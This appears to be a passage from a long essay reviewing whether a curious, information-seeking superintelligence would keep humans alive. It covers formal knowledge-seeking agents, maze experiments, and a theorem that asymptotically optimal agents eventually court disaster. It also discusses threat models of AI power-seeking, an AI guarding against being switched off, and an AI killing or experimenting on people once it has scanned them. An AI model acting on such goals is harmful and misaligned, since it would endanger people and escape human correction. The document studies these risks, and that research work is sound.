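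They reply that human curiosity already reflects a rough estimate of what is worth investigating. People are very curious about a squawking noise in the bathroom, slightly curious about a discoloured patch of ground, and not at all curious about waking up with a hand still attached to the wrist. Evolution shaped these instincts over an enormous number of cases. Another kind of mind could study the same cases, notice that some sorts of information prove useful for reasons nobody foresaw, and adopt a policy of checking every squawk but digging up odd patches only when digging takes little effort.

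Suppose 1 patch in 50 has something hidden in it, worth 100 units on average. Digging up a new patch is then worth 2 units on average, so the agent should dig whenever digging uses up less than that, even if it doesn't know what it might find.

The reply is weaker for very rare discoveries. If 1 patch in a million hides something worth 10 million units, each patch is worth 10 units on average. But an agent that has dug up 1,000 patches has almost certainly found nothing, and has no reason in its own record to continue. A curious agent would keep digging, as would an agent that began with a high enough estimate of the chance of a great find, and both would waste their effort if there was nothing there. In this respect curiosity works like a prior, which can be a bad one. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that people long found an angry Thor a satisfying explanation of lightning, while the mathematics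 that actually explains it often bores students.

Limited computing power is another reason to expect a general drive to seek information, though an agent could override that drive when it conflicted with its goals. An agent can't calculate the value of every possible observation, so it needs rules of thumb about what to investigate, and one such rule might be to put a fixed value on learning. Chess programmers did something similar for decades. No program could search to the end of the game, so they had programs count a pawn as worth about a point. Such a program still gives up the pawn when it finds a checkmate.

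The most serious objection is that an AI doesn't choose its first goals, which come from training. Burda and colleagues, for example, trained agents that were rewarded only for prediction errors. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that language models may get some instrumental strategies mixed into their final goals, as people did. They add that an AI rewarded early on for exploring at random might develop its own instincts and desires about valuable information. They still think a superintelligence would most likely pursue information purely by calculating its usefulness, though they don't consider this guaranteed. They are more confident that an AI would not care about specifically human curiosity. Their position seems reasonable, and it implies that an AI won't necessarily become curious as it becomes more capable, but that ruling out curiosity in a particular AI requires knowing how its developers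 trained it.

### Agents that want only information

Researchers have defined several agents that want nothing except information, so the idea is at least coherent. They started from AIXI, an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter proposed as a model of maximal intelligence. AIXI, which no real computer could run, considers every environment that a computer program could simulate and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011) removed the reward and gave the agent the goal of exploring its world as well as possible, so that it would need no teacher.

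Write e for a sequence of observations that the agent might make before some fixed time if it follows a certain policy. Its probability for e is an average over its hypotheses h about the environment:

P(e) = sum over all hypotheses h of P(h) × P(e, given h)

Orseau's entropy-seeking agent chooses the policy with the highest average surprisal:

entropy-seeking value = sum over all sequences e of P(e) × −log2 P(e)

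The information-seeking agent of Orseau and colleagues chooses the policy with the highest expected information gain about which hypothesis is true:

information-seeking value = sum over all h of P(h) × sum over all e of P(e, given h) × log2 [P(e, given h) / P(e)]

Suppose a screen shows one of 1,024 symbols at random, and the agent knows this. Every hypothesis gives each symbol a probability of 1/1,024, so the average P(e) is also 1/1,024. The entropy-seeking agent values one look at the screen at 10 bits, compared with the 1 bit it expects from the treasure detector. In the information-seeking agent's formula, the fraction in the square brackets is 1 for every symbol. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so this agent values the screen at 0 bits and the detector at 0.278 bits.

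If nothing in the world is random, the two agents want the same thing. Each hypothesis then predicts a single sequence with probability 1, the fraction becomes 1/P(e), and the second formula turns into the first. An observation can surprise either agent only because the agent doesn't yet know which hypothesis is true.

According to Leike and Hutter's *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), both agents are "strongly asymptotically optimal" in all deterministic environments that a program could compute, meaning that the value of their behaviour converges to the best value possible. The information-seeking agent also learns to predict the results of actions it doesn't take, which AIXI generally does not. Neither agent is practical. Leike and Hutter show that a program could approach nearly optimal versions of both by revising its answers indefinitely, but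 nobody would know when the answers had become good.

### Curious agents in a maze

In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017) ran simplified versions of such agents in a maze on a 10-by-10 grid. An agent could see only which of the four neighbouring tiles were walls. It lost 1 point for walking onto an empty tile and 10 for bumping into a wall. One tile, which looked like any other, held a dispenser that gave 100 points three times out of four. The agents planned six steps ahead, and the researchers averaged the results over 50 runs.

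In one version, the agents knew the layout of the maze and were unsure only where the dispenser was. Once the information-seeking agent had found it, it had nothing left to learn, so it wandered at random. The entropy-seeking agents stayed at the dispenser, because its irregular payments were the only unpredictable thing left in the maze. In the other version, the agents were unsure about every tile, and the information-seeking agent explored much more than the others. In one run it found the dispenser early, ignored it and kept exploring. By step 440 it had discovered more than 90% of the maze and was still revisiting tiles to improve its estimates. The reward-seeking agent, an approximation of AIXI, had more or less stopped exploring by step 150.

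*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016), the master's thesis behind this work, also includes a maze with a tile that produces random observations. The entropy-seeking agents got stuck on it and did not explore, while the information-seeking agent explored normally. When the agents knew the layout, the entropy-seeking agents collected considerably more reward than the agent that was trying to collect reward, a result for which Aslanides had no good explanation. Staying near the unpredictable dispenser must have helped them.

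Aslanides and colleagues changed only the utility function, so their maze experiments show that the choice of information measure changes behaviour even when two agents have the same beliefs and plan in the same way. The mazes are too small to show what a large AI system would do.

### Whether reward is enough

AIXI plans perfectly given its own beliefs, but Leike and Hutter report that it explores too little to correct the biases in its prior. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* gives an example in which an agent can press one of two buttons at each step. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 at every step after that, but the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that it will always give 0. The agent gives each future step 10% less weight than the one before.

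At the start, the agent thinks there is a 25% chance that the second button already pays. Trying it once has an expected value of 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875 on a scale where always pressing the first button is worth 0.5, so the agent should try it. If it presses the second button at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes 99% sure that the button will never pay. Another try is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent goes back to the first button for good and will never find out if the second starts to pay at step 1,000.

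Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp is designed to fix AIXI's tendency to explore too little. It behaves like AIXI most of the time, but whenever its expected information gain exceeds a threshold, which falls over time, it stops pursuing reward and follows an information-seeking policy for a while. Leike and Hutter describe Lattimore's proof that, if the agent discounts the future steeply enough, its performance approaches the best possible on average over time in every computable environment.

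This supports the idea that an agent needs a separate drive to learn, but only for designers who want a guarantee. The agent with the two buttons has made no mistake by its own standards. It has judged, given its evidence, that another try isn't worth the lost reward, so it would have no reason to install Lattimore's repair in itself. A designer who distrusts the agent's prior might install it anyway.

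### Active inference

In active inference, a theory that the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others developed to explain how brains work, wanting information is part of the objective from the beginning. The theory represents an agent's goals as probabilities. The agent assigns a high "preferred" probability to the observations it wants, and then chooses the plan with the highest total of two terms:

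score of a plan = expected information gain + expected log2 of the preferred probability of what the agent will observe

(Active inference researchers usually reverse the signs and speak of minimising "expected free energy".)

Suppose an active-inference agent gives finding the treasure a preferred probability 1,024 times as high as missing it. Finding it then adds 10 bits more to the score than missing it. Reading a treasure's ten-bit serial number also adds 10 bits, if the agent counts serial numbers among the facts it is unsure of. So the agent is indifferent between finding the treasure without learning anything and missing it but learning a serial number. An agent that valued information only for improving its decisions would place no value on the number. If the preferred probabilities differed by a factor of a million, finding the treasure would add about 20 bits more than missing it,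 and the active-inference agent would choose the treasure. Such an agent is therefore curious in the sense that information is one of its final goals, and the strength of its other preferences determines how much it will give up to learn something.

*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (Hayashi and Takahashi, 2025) concludes that AIXI already has a built-in drive to reduce its uncertainty. The paper converts AIXI's expected rewards into probabilities, so that the action with the highest expected reward becomes the most probable one, and then shows that AIXI's rule for choosing actions has the form of minimising free energy. But the conversion doesn't change AIXI's choices. An agent that gives up on the second button after step 100 still gives up on it under the new description, and is no more curious than before.

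### From curiosity to control

Hayashi and Takahashi's more worrying claim is that such a drive leads an agent to seek control over its environment, even if control brings no extra reward. They rely on a measure called empowerment:

empowerment = the largest possible mutual information between the agent's next actions and what happens afterwards

An agent in a room with ten working light switches can produce any of 1,024 patterns of light, so it has 10 bits of empowerment, while an agent whose actions make no difference has 0. According to Hayashi and Takahashi, most earlier work explained power-seeking as a way to get reward. In their example, an agent chooses between a region where it can do many things and one where it can do few, and both offer the same short-term reward. An agent that cares only about reward might be indifferent, but one that seeks empowerment prefers the first region.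 They warn that the concern about power-seeking applies even to an AI scientist that pursues the truth purely out of intellectual curiosity.

The mathematical argument uses Self-AIXI, a version of AIXI that learns by predicting its own actions instead of searching through every possible plan. Hayashi and Takahashi add a term to its objective for the gap between the agent's predicted behaviour and optimal behaviour. They then derive an equation for "variational" empowerment, an estimate that a learning agent could use in practice:

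variational empowerment = empowerment − gap

As the agent learns, the gap shrinks to zero and variational empowerment rises. They take this to mean that the agent maximises its empowerment.

That conclusion does not follow from the equation. Suppose the agent in the locked room starts with a gap of 3 bits. As it learns, its variational empowerment rises from −3 bits to 0 because the estimate becomes more accurate, but the agent still controls nothing. The example of the two regions doesn't support the conclusion either, because it assumes an agent that already seeks empowerment. Hayashi and Takahashi describe their results as mainly conceptual and report no experiments. They assume that the agent gives the true environment some probability from the start, has unlimited computing power and memory, and can calculate its empowerment well enough.

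Seeking empowerment and seeking information gain can also require different actions. An agent that knows how ten light switches work has 10 bits of empowerment and nothing to learn from them. An astronomer can learn a great deal from distant stars but cannot affect them. A simpler reason to expect a curious AI to seek power is that telescopes, laboratories and computers help it find things out. This is the usual argument that agents with many different goals want resources, and it applies at least as well to learning as to making titanium cubes.

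### Exploring everything

An agent that wants only information has some reason to protect itself. Orseau and colleagues show that their information-seeking agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, which makes sense if a trapped agent has nothing more to learn. But such an agent can become willing to risk a trap once it has little else to learn. Suppose it can learn 100 bits by exploring a building and 5 more behind a locked door, and thinks there is a 10% chance that the door leads to a trap where it would learn nothing further. It expects about 95 bits if it opens the door first and about 105 if it leaves the door until last. It will therefore explore the building first and then open the door, despite the risk.

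Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Marcus Hutter proved a more general result about danger in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. It applies to reward-seeking agents that are strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, including random ones. This means that the agent's performance must approach the best still possible from its current situation. The theorem also assumes that the agent's actual environment has no "heaven", meaning that no course of action brings nearly the maximum reward forever. Under these conditions, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. For example, the agent will eventually either be destroyed or become unable to destroy itself.

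The proof first shows that the agent has to try everything over and over. Suppose it jumps off a certain kind of cliff five times, survives, and never does so again, although it keeps coming across such cliffs. There is a computable world that matches everything the agent has seen, but in which the sixth jump brings maximum reward forever. The agent can't rule out being in that world, where never jumping again would keep its performance below the best possible. So an agent that is asymptotically optimal in every world has to jump a sixth time, and by the same argument a seventh. If each jump has a 1% chance of destroying it, the chance that it survives 1,000 jumps is about 1 in 23,000, and the chance that it survives forever is zero.

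The agent avoids destruction only if, after some point, it never again gets a recognisable opportunity with even a small fixed chance of destroying itself. Cohen, Catt and Hutter call this being "incapacitated". The word doesn't suit a chess program, which never had such an opportunity. But they argue that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose most of its abilities before it could no longer destroy itself, since even a pen gives a person the means.

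The theorem does not apply to every curious AI, only to asymptotically optimal agents, which must eventually do as well as possible in every conceivable world. AIXI isn't asymptotically optimal. It weighs the value of information against the danger and may decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk, which Cohen, Catt and Hutter consider reasonable. One of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, though it bothered him that he might be missing out. An asymptotically optimal agent could not leave such a question open forever.

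The result matters for safety because much reinforcement learning research assumes that an agent can get from any situation to any other, so no mistake is permanent. This is true of a video game that restarts, but not of a car on a road. The theorem also covers any event the agent would observe, including harm to other people. If an agent of this kind keeps getting opportunities to cause a disaster, each with at least some fixed chance of success, it will eventually cause one.

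Designers therefore have to give up the guarantee that an agent will eventually do as well as possible in every environment, and choose another goal. Researchers have tried penalising risk, letting the agent explore in a simulator, and allowing only actions that it can probably undo. Cohen, Catt and Hutter propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. The agent in Cohen's earlier work with Vellambi and Hutter did the same, but Mentee plans further ahead. They prove that Mentee eventually performs at least as well as the mentor. In a simple test environment where some mistakes were permanent, Mentee did better than existing asymptotically optimal agents and its own rather weak mentor.

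Mentee relies entirely on its mentor for safety during exploration, so an agent learning to fly should have a pilot as its mentor. A mentor who can recognise danger as it arises could instead watch the agent and block its risky actions. This would interfere less with the agent, but Cohen, Catt and Hutter think it would often fail in complicated environments. People avoid many disastrous sequences of actions simply because they are too long and strange to think of, and might not recognise one as dangerous when an AI began carrying it out.

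## Whether an information-seeking AI would keep people alive

An AI that had to try everything would be dangerous to people. Several writers argue that an AI that seeks information would instead protect people, because it could learn more from them than from anything else in the known universe.

### Musk's curious AI

The best-known version comes from Elon Musk. In July 2023, when his company xAI was new, he said the safest AI would probably be one that was as curious and truthful as possible. He reasoned that a superintelligence would find humanity more interesting than all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system combined (quoted in Fortune, 2023). He preferred this to programming morality into an AI, because somebody would have to decide whose morality to use.

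Musk still held this idea in February 2026, when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that killing everyone would let an AI build only slightly more robots, while it would "lose the information associated with humanity" and never see how people might develop. He didn't expect people to stay in control of something vastly more intelligent, and he called his predictions probabilities, not certainties. His rocket company, SpaceX, acquired xAI in early 2026, according to ChainCatcher. TechRepublic's *Historic SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Starlink, AI, and Mars Ambitions* quotes SpaceX's aim "to understand the true nature of the universe". In an interview broadcast in October 2026, which Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026) translated into Chinese, Musk again said he wanted developers to make AI curious, so that it would value human civilisation as a sample of evolution.

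By December Musk was also suggesting other goals. Freedom Bunker's *Elon Musk Makes Unsettling Prediction About The Future Of God* (2026) quotes him as wanting to "imbue AI with those values", meaning freedom of thought and action, self-expression and reward for merit. In Huxiu's translation of the same interview, he proposes that an AI might maximise the total freedom of action of all people, a goal that would protect people whether or not they were interesting.

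The blogger Scott Alexander replied to the original plan in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). He liked its spirit, but thought it wouldn't work and would be bad if it did. Training rewards some behaviour and discourages the rest, but many different goals can produce the same behaviour. An AI that uncovers Mayan cities in Guatemala and sends probes to Neptune's moons may seem to have the right kind of curiosity, even though its actual goal may be to know the position of every atom in the solar system. Once it was powerful enough, it could achieve that goal by emptying the solar system.

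Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*. In 2025, xAI told its chatbot Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well supported, and Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler". The incident is good evidence that xAI could not reliably control what Grok said, but much weaker evidence about what a superintelligence would want. The remaining disagreements arise even if an AI does seek information, whether for its own sake or because it is useful.

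### People as a source of data

*Instrumental Convergence to Complexity Preservation*, a LessWrong essay, argues that almost any superintelligence would spare people, whatever its goals. Like Schmidhuber, it treats learning as compression. Better compression means more accurate beliefs, which help with any goal, so every superintelligence would want more complex things to compress. The universe is mostly empty space, and human civilisation is the richest known source of complexity. Even an AI that wanted only paperclips might one day have to compete with an AI that wanted only screwdrivers, and something it had learned from people might help it win.

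*AI Needs Us?*, a second LessWrong essay, begins with an AI that wants as much knowledge as possible. Its main point is that a model always leaves out part of what it represents. However good the AI's model of humanity became, the AI could find out what was missing only by observing real people.

Turchin (2021) wrote *Message to Any Future AI* to an unfriendly AI, in the hope that it will read the text early in its development. He estimates that such a message has about a 1% chance of making an unsafe AI safer. One of his arguments is that killing everyone is irreversible, whereas an AI that spares people can still kill them later if it finds a reason to.

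The treasure hunt shows how much this option might be worth. Suppose a villager saw someone bury the treasure and has told the agent where it is. There is a 10% chance that the agent will later have to find a second treasure, also buried at one of two sites, and the villager knows which one. Her help in that second hunt would raise the agent's expected utility from 50 to 100. Keeping her alive is therefore worth 0.1 × 50 = 5 units now, and the agent should do so if that takes less than 5 units.

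Because killing a person is irreversible, the agent has a limited reason to wait. The value of waiting depends on how likely the agent is to need her and whether anything else could replace her.

### Whether a record could replace living people

*AI Needs Us?* uses Kolmogorov complexity to argue that nothing else could provide the information a person does. The shortest program that reproduces every moment and thought of a person's life might be as long as a full record of that life, so there may be no way to summarise a person without losing information.

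But information that can't be summarised can still be copied, as when the results of a million coin flips are stored on a memory card. If people are very complex, a full record of them will be long, but that doesn't mean they have to stay alive once the record exists. Turchin himself recommends uploading, or copying people's minds into a computer, as a way to preserve the unique information in each person using few resources. He estimates that a few milligrams of advanced computing material could hold the data about humanity.

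Opponents of the hopeful view expect an AI to take this route. Alexander predicts that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everyone and then vaporise the originals as an inconvenience. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI that values people as historical relics might preserve their brains "in amber" or store a file describing how their atoms were arranged.

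A good scan also reduces the value of keeping the villager alive. If the agent could use the scan to bring her back for 20 units, keeping her alive would save it only 0.1 × 20 = 2 units on average. If it could read the answer directly from the scan, keeping her alive would save it nothing.

We don't yet know how good a scan has to be. In 1986, biologists published a map of all the connections between a roundworm's 302 neurons, but for decades nobody could use it to reproduce most of the worm's behavior. The map didn't show how strong the connections were or how they changed. Researchers could test better methods by scanning an animal without harming it and checking whether the scan predicted what it later did and remembered.

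Until an AI can make scans of people that pass such tests, killing them would destroy information it could not recover. The argument that an AI would keep people alive for their data is therefore strongest early in its development. But Turchin points out that this is also when the AI has most reason to guard against people switching it off, and when the carbon and energy in their bodies would be most useful to it.

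Even a perfect scan records only what people are like at the time of the scan. Musk's argument is partly about what people will do next, and to learn that without living people, the AI would have to run a simulation.

### Whether simulation could supply the rest

*Instrumental Convergence to Complexity Preservation* calls simulation "sterile" because an AI that runs a simulation works out the implications of what it already knows without learning anything new about the world.

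That claim is too strong for any mind with limited computing power, as AlphaZero's success at chess shows. But the argument is stronger for people than for chess, because chess has a complete set of rules and nobody has one for human society. If an AI's model wrongly assumed that people never forgive an insult, every society it simulated would contain the same mistake, even if it simulated a billion of them.

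*AI Needs Us?* adds that people may be impossible to predict even with a good model. It cites a calculation about billiard balls by the physicist Michael Berry. Predicting the ninth collision requires accounting for the gravity of a person standing next to the table, and predicting the 56th requires accounting for every particle in the universe. Human history presumably contains many events that are just as sensitive to small influences, so an AI could not work out exactly what people would do over the next thousand years.

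An information-seeking AI may not need to keep people alive to learn about them. A player can learn almost everything useful about billiards from a simulated table, even though nobody can predict the 56th collision in a real game. This works because the simulated games are typical of real ones, even if they don't match any particular game. Most of what an AI might seek to learn about intelligent life is also about what typically happens. Alexander expects it to use low-fidelity simulations where it can, like the citizens in *SimCity*, who consist of little more than preferences about traffic.

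In the comments on *AI Needs Us?*, the author doubts that an AI could calibrate its simulations of humanity. One commenter replies that even if simulation is possible, the AI needs the original to verify it. This is probably the best reply, since a model of people has to be tested against people. The number of people required depends on the question. To estimate to within about 3 percentage points what share of people hold an opinion, an AI would need a random sample of about 1,000, whether the population was a million or 8 billion.

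Learning about rare cases requires observing far more people. *AI Needs Us?* stresses that outliers can change a whole society, and a coarse model is likely to miss them. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one person with a one-in-a-million trait, an AI would have to observe about 3 million people, and for a one-in-a-billion trait, about 3 billion. An AI that cared about very rare people would therefore have some reason to keep a large population, unless it could work out how to produce such people deliberately.

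Simulating people may also raise a moral problem. *AI Needs Us?* quotes Iain M. Banks's novel *The Hydrogen Sonata*, in which an accurate simulation of a society contains beings that hope and suffer, so switching it off amounts to genocide. That would matter to an AI that already cared about such beings, but Alexander says a merely curious AI wouldn't care whether its simulated people were conscious.

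Researchers could test how well a society can be simulated by building a model of it from records up to a certain date, using the model to generate many possible futures, and comparing those with what happened. If important kinds of events kept happening that none of the simulated futures included, real people would still be supplying information that the simulation lacked.

### Whether people would run out of things to teach

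Alexander expects an information-seeking AI to lose interest in flourishing people once it has learned what happens when they flourish. He compares this to scientists who have sometimes built colonies of very contented rats to see what would happen. Once they knew, he says, they went back to experiments such as timing how long rats struggle before they drown.

Later genomes can add much less information than the first. The first takes about 6 billion bits to store, and a second person's adds 1% to that. A child whose parents' genomes are both already stored adds only about 5,000 bits, enough to list some 70 new mutations and the places where the parents' chromosomes recombined. By this measure, the AI would learn over a million times as much from the first person as from the child.

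People offer more information than their genomes contain, because they keep making new things. The theorem that limits total information gain applies to a fixed set of questions, but a civilisation that invents calculus or jazz raises new ones. Writers who hope an information-seeking AI would keep people alive can argue that an AI that killed everyone in 1600 would have missed both inventions. But a superintelligence might invent similar things much faster by itself, and it would then soon learn little from people's inventions.

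*Instrumental Convergence to Complexity Preservation* replies that there might always be one more useful pattern in human civilisation, however small the chance. But there might also always be one more in beetles, volcanoes and distant galaxies, so that chance is a reason to study people only if the AI couldn't learn more by studying something else.

Musk told Patel that an AI trying to understand the universe would want to know where humanity will go. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, responds in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* that this question is easiest to answer if humanity doesn't go anywhere.

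Whether this is a good objection depends on exactly what the AI wants. Suppose it thinks that a human colony has eight equally likely futures. If it watches to see which one happens, it will gain 3 bits of information. If it destroys the colony, it will gain nothing from watching, but it will be as certain of the colony's future as if it had watched, and sooner. An AI that wanted to gain information would watch, while one that wanted to minimize its uncertainty would have a reason to destroy the colony. The two goals lead to the same observations when the AI can only watch, but to different actions once it can change what it is watching.

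Researchers could get some evidence on whether returns from human writing diminish by training a model on text up to a given year, then measuring how much each further year of text improved its understanding of people, compared with the same effort spent on other sources. If the improvement stayed steady as models became more capable, that would favour the hopeful view. If it shrank towards zero, that would favour Alexander's.

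### Whether people are worth the matter and energy

Even if an AI could still learn from people, it might learn more by using their atoms for something else. Turchin tries to show that those atoms are almost worthless to it. He allows 10 tons of material to keep each person alive in space, and compares the total for everyone with the easily reached solid material in the inner solar system, about half of which is the Earth.

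| What the AI keeps | Mass it has to set aside |
|---|---|
| Data about humanity | A few milligrams |
| A small group of people in one space base | Several thousand tons |
| Everyone, in space habitats | About 100 billion tons |
| The Earth | 6 × 10^21 tons |

Keeping everyone alive in space would use less than one part in 100 billion of the available material, while leaving the Earth intact would use half of it. Turchin accepts that an AI in a hurry to surround the Sun with machinery might dismantle the planet, but he asks it not to, partly because a planet like the Earth may be very rare and so informative in itself. An AI that spared the Earth would also have to let sunlight reach it, but only about one part in 2 billion of the Sun's output.

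Patel asked Musk whether people are the most interesting collection of atoms. Musk answered that they are more interesting than rocks or a few extra copies of the same robot. Patel suggested that an AI could make a million different kinds of robot, and Zvi asks why an AI that cared about variety would make its robots identical. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that there would inevitably be more interesting ways to use people's matter and energy, and that an AI could build other minds to study. They add that if an AI wanted truth above all, happy, healthy and free people would be an inefficient way to produce it.

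A commenter on *AI Needs Us?* argues that a superintelligence that wanted interesting things could make better ones than those that merely happen to exist, such as planets and people, because these were never designed to be interesting. Alexander's example is a species of intelligent lizard-people. This also answers the claim that simulation is sterile, because the lizard-people would be as real as humans.

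These are good reasons to think that people would not be the most informative use of their atoms. But whether the AI spares them may depend more on how useful it finds additional matter. If every ton is as useful as the last, it would spare people only if they taught it more than anything else it could build from 100 billion tons, including new telescopes and laboratories, and that seems very unlikely.

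If extra matter becomes less useful as the AI gets more of it, people need to be worth only as much as its least useful 100 billion tons to be spared. Suppose each doubling of its material adds one unit of value. Giving up one part in 100 billion would then reduce that value by about 0.000000000014 units, so the AI would spare people if they had even a tiny amount left to teach it. It might well make lizard-people too. Turchin makes the much stronger claim that people are worth 1% of the value of all the resources an AI could have, but he doesn't show how he gets that figure.

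Another commenter on *AI Needs Us?* objects that the same argument implies an AI that wanted to learn as much as possible would turn people into computers for calculating pi, since the only way to know more digits is to compute them. The author replies that an AI would prefer more complex things. Kolmogorov complexity is higher for people than for the digits of pi, but it is even higher for random noise.

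Nobody can currently observe how much a superintelligence would value additional matter. But researchers could put information-seeking agents in a small simulated world with one source of information that couldn't be replaced, and see whether the agents destroyed it when it took up 1% of their resources, or a thousandth of 1%. The researchers should repeat the test with agents that value every unit of resources equally and with agents that value each additional unit less than the last.

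### Whether people would want the life on offer

An AI might keep people for study in conditions they would hate. *Instrumental Convergence to Complexity Preservation* argues that the AI would leave them alone, because interfering would contaminate its data, much as another model's output contaminates a language model's training data. The AI might even hide its existence, watch from a distance and expand elsewhere in the universe. The essay compares this to how people leave isolated islanders alone and sterilise Mars probes. In his conversation with Patel, Musk mentioned protected areas for chimpanzees.

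Alexander replies that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and this "rarely ends well for the fruit flies". An AI might find suffering more interesting than happiness, keep people in tanks, or let half the population flourish and use the other half as a control group. If its curiosity resembled people's, it might be especially interested in conflict, since people write far more novels about conflict than about harmony.

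The contamination argument is right about some questions. An AI that wants to know how people behave without interference should leave them alone. But it can't learn what a famine or a new drug does to people by watching a society that has neither. Experiments answer such questions much better, and an experimenter needs only one untouched group for comparison. An AI with a thousand inhabited planets could leave one alone and experiment on the other 999. It would also have less reason to preserve any of those populations as it got better at making people.

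The United States government paid for invasive experiments on chimpanzees until the 2010s, mainly out of curiosity. People have also set aside land for chimpanzees, in large part out of concern for them. An AI that had only curiosity would have no such concern to restrain it.

An information-seeking AI might not need many people, either. If it wanted a living example of the species, the outcome in the table's second row would be enough, just as a zoo doesn't need a million sloths to show visitors one. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a stranger outcome, in which an AI kills everyone but keeps records, meets aliens in space and sells them a copy. The aliens then run digital people in something like a zoo. Yudkowsky and Soares call this the most plausible story they know in which people go on living after such an AI, though they don't consider it a happy one.

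No measure of information takes account of how people feel, so none can settle whether people kept alive for an AI's experiments would have lives worth living. Researchers could find out how much information a particular AI would give up to avoid hurting its subjects. If it would give up none, the subjects' wellbeing would depend on whether the most informative experiments happened to be pleasant.

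### How the measure changes the answer

If the AI measures information by surprise, almost any source of noise is better than people. Human speech conveys about 39 bits a second, so if all 8 billion people talked without stopping, they would produce about 312 billion bits a second. About 312 devices that each generated a billion random bits a second would match them. Alexander worries about this because he suspects that most formal definitions of curiosity would give an extremely high score to some stimulus that people would find very boring.

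An AI that wanted information gain would ignore the noise once it knew it was noise. It would probably find people fascinating at first, because they are complicated and it could learn to predict them better. Its interest would decline as its predictions improved, unless people kept changing in ways it couldn't anticipate.

Measures based on construction give the highest scores to whatever would be hardest to rebuild. People score highly because evolution took about 4 billion years to produce them and nobody could repeat its accidents. But a detailed record scores just as highly if an AI can rebuild people from it. Benthall's proposal to reward a machine for continuing human history had the same problem.

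| What the AI wants | Why it might keep people | What could replace them |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise | They are hard to predict | Random noise |
| As little uncertainty as possible | It would need to study them to predict them | An empty planet |
| Information gain | They can still teach it something | New species or experiments, once it understands people |
| Things that are hard to rebuild | Nobody could repeat their history | A detailed stored copy |
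| Information useful for another goal | They know or can do something it needs | A cheaper source of the same answer |

The last row covers an AI that seeks information only because it is useful, which is the kind most of the theory of convergent goals describes. It would keep the villager alive as long as it might need her and could not learn what she knows with fewer resources. If it could copy her memory using 1 unit, and feeding her took 3, it would make the copy and stop feeding her.

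## What experiments on people and AI systems show

An AI that copied the villager's memory and then stopped feeding her would want information only for its uses. People and other animals often want information for its own sake too. *Merits of Curiosity*, by Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, mentions experiments in which people risked an electric shock just to learn the secret of a magic trick, and monkeys gave up juice for information about future rewards.

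These results don't show what kind of information people want. *Developmental Change in What Elicits Curiosity* (Liquin, Callaway and Lombrozo, 2021) gives the example of a magic trick, which surprises the audience, leaves them unsure how it worked and gives them hope of learning something if they question the magician. Any of the three might be the reason they are curious.

### Surprise, uncertainty and expected learning

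In *Quantifying Curiosity*, the same three psychologists had already found a way to separate these causes. They asked 101 adults to supervise imaginary miners who dug in one of two mines and found either gold or rocks. On 30% of the digs, a bandit stole any gold and left rocks. After each of 50 digs, participants rated from 0 to 100 how curious they were about whether the bandit had come. Rocks could mean a bad mine or a theft, but gold meant the bandit had not come. Gold from a bad mine was therefore surprising but left no uncertainty about the bandit.

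For every dig, a Bayesian model calculated how surprising the result was, how unsure an ideal learner would be, and how much that learner could expect to learn from being told whether the bandit had come. A second experiment, with 99 adults, used sequences of digs that earlier players had chosen. The table shows how much of the variation in curiosity each quantity explained on its own.

| Quantity | First experiment | Second experiment |
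|---|---|---|
| Surprise, allowing for the bandit | 0.1% | 5% (more surprise, less curiosity) |
| Surprise, ignoring the bandit | 15% | 8% |
| Uncertainty about the mine | 3% | 2% |
| Expected information gain about the bandit | 16% | 27% |
| Expected information gain about the mine | 31% | 22% |

The two kinds of expected information gain together explained 32.5% of the variation in the first experiment and 30% in the second. Adding surprise and uncertainty about the mine raised these figures only to 33% and 31%. This is good evidence that people are most curious when they expect to learn something, though about two thirds of the variation was left unexplained. The experiments can't separate uncertainty about the bandit from expected learning about it, because a truthful answer would remove all of that uncertainty, which makes the two quantities equal.

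In the 2021 study, Liquin and colleagues tested 55 adults and 55 children aged five to nine, using candy machines and a squirrel that interfered on a third of the turns. The squirrel gave candy to some participants and took it away from others. Participants were more curious about whichever result the squirrel could have caused, so they weren't just reacting to bad luck. Expected learning about the squirrel was about twice as strongly associated with curiosity in adults as in children (coefficients of 0.53 and 0.27). After accounting for expected learning, the researchers found little sign that surprise or uncertainty affected adults' curiosity. Children were also more curious when they were more uncertain and, unexpectedly, when the result was less surprising.

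In both studies people only rated their curiosity. They couldn't look for the answer, so nobody had to give anything up to get it.

### Drawn to whatever is new

People who have to search for something may behave differently. For *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) built a maze of images, each with three buttons leading to other images. Six images formed a path to a prize and two were traps. Another part of the maze worked like a noisy television with a channel button. One button on the fourth image of the path led to a random image from a set of 50. On each image in that set, two buttons led to another random image from the set and the third led back to the path.

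The researchers told participants that there were three prizes, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, and that they had to find a prize five times. Each participant kept reaching the same prize, but its value varied from person to person, so some had good reason to keep looking and others had none. The analysis covers 57 people.

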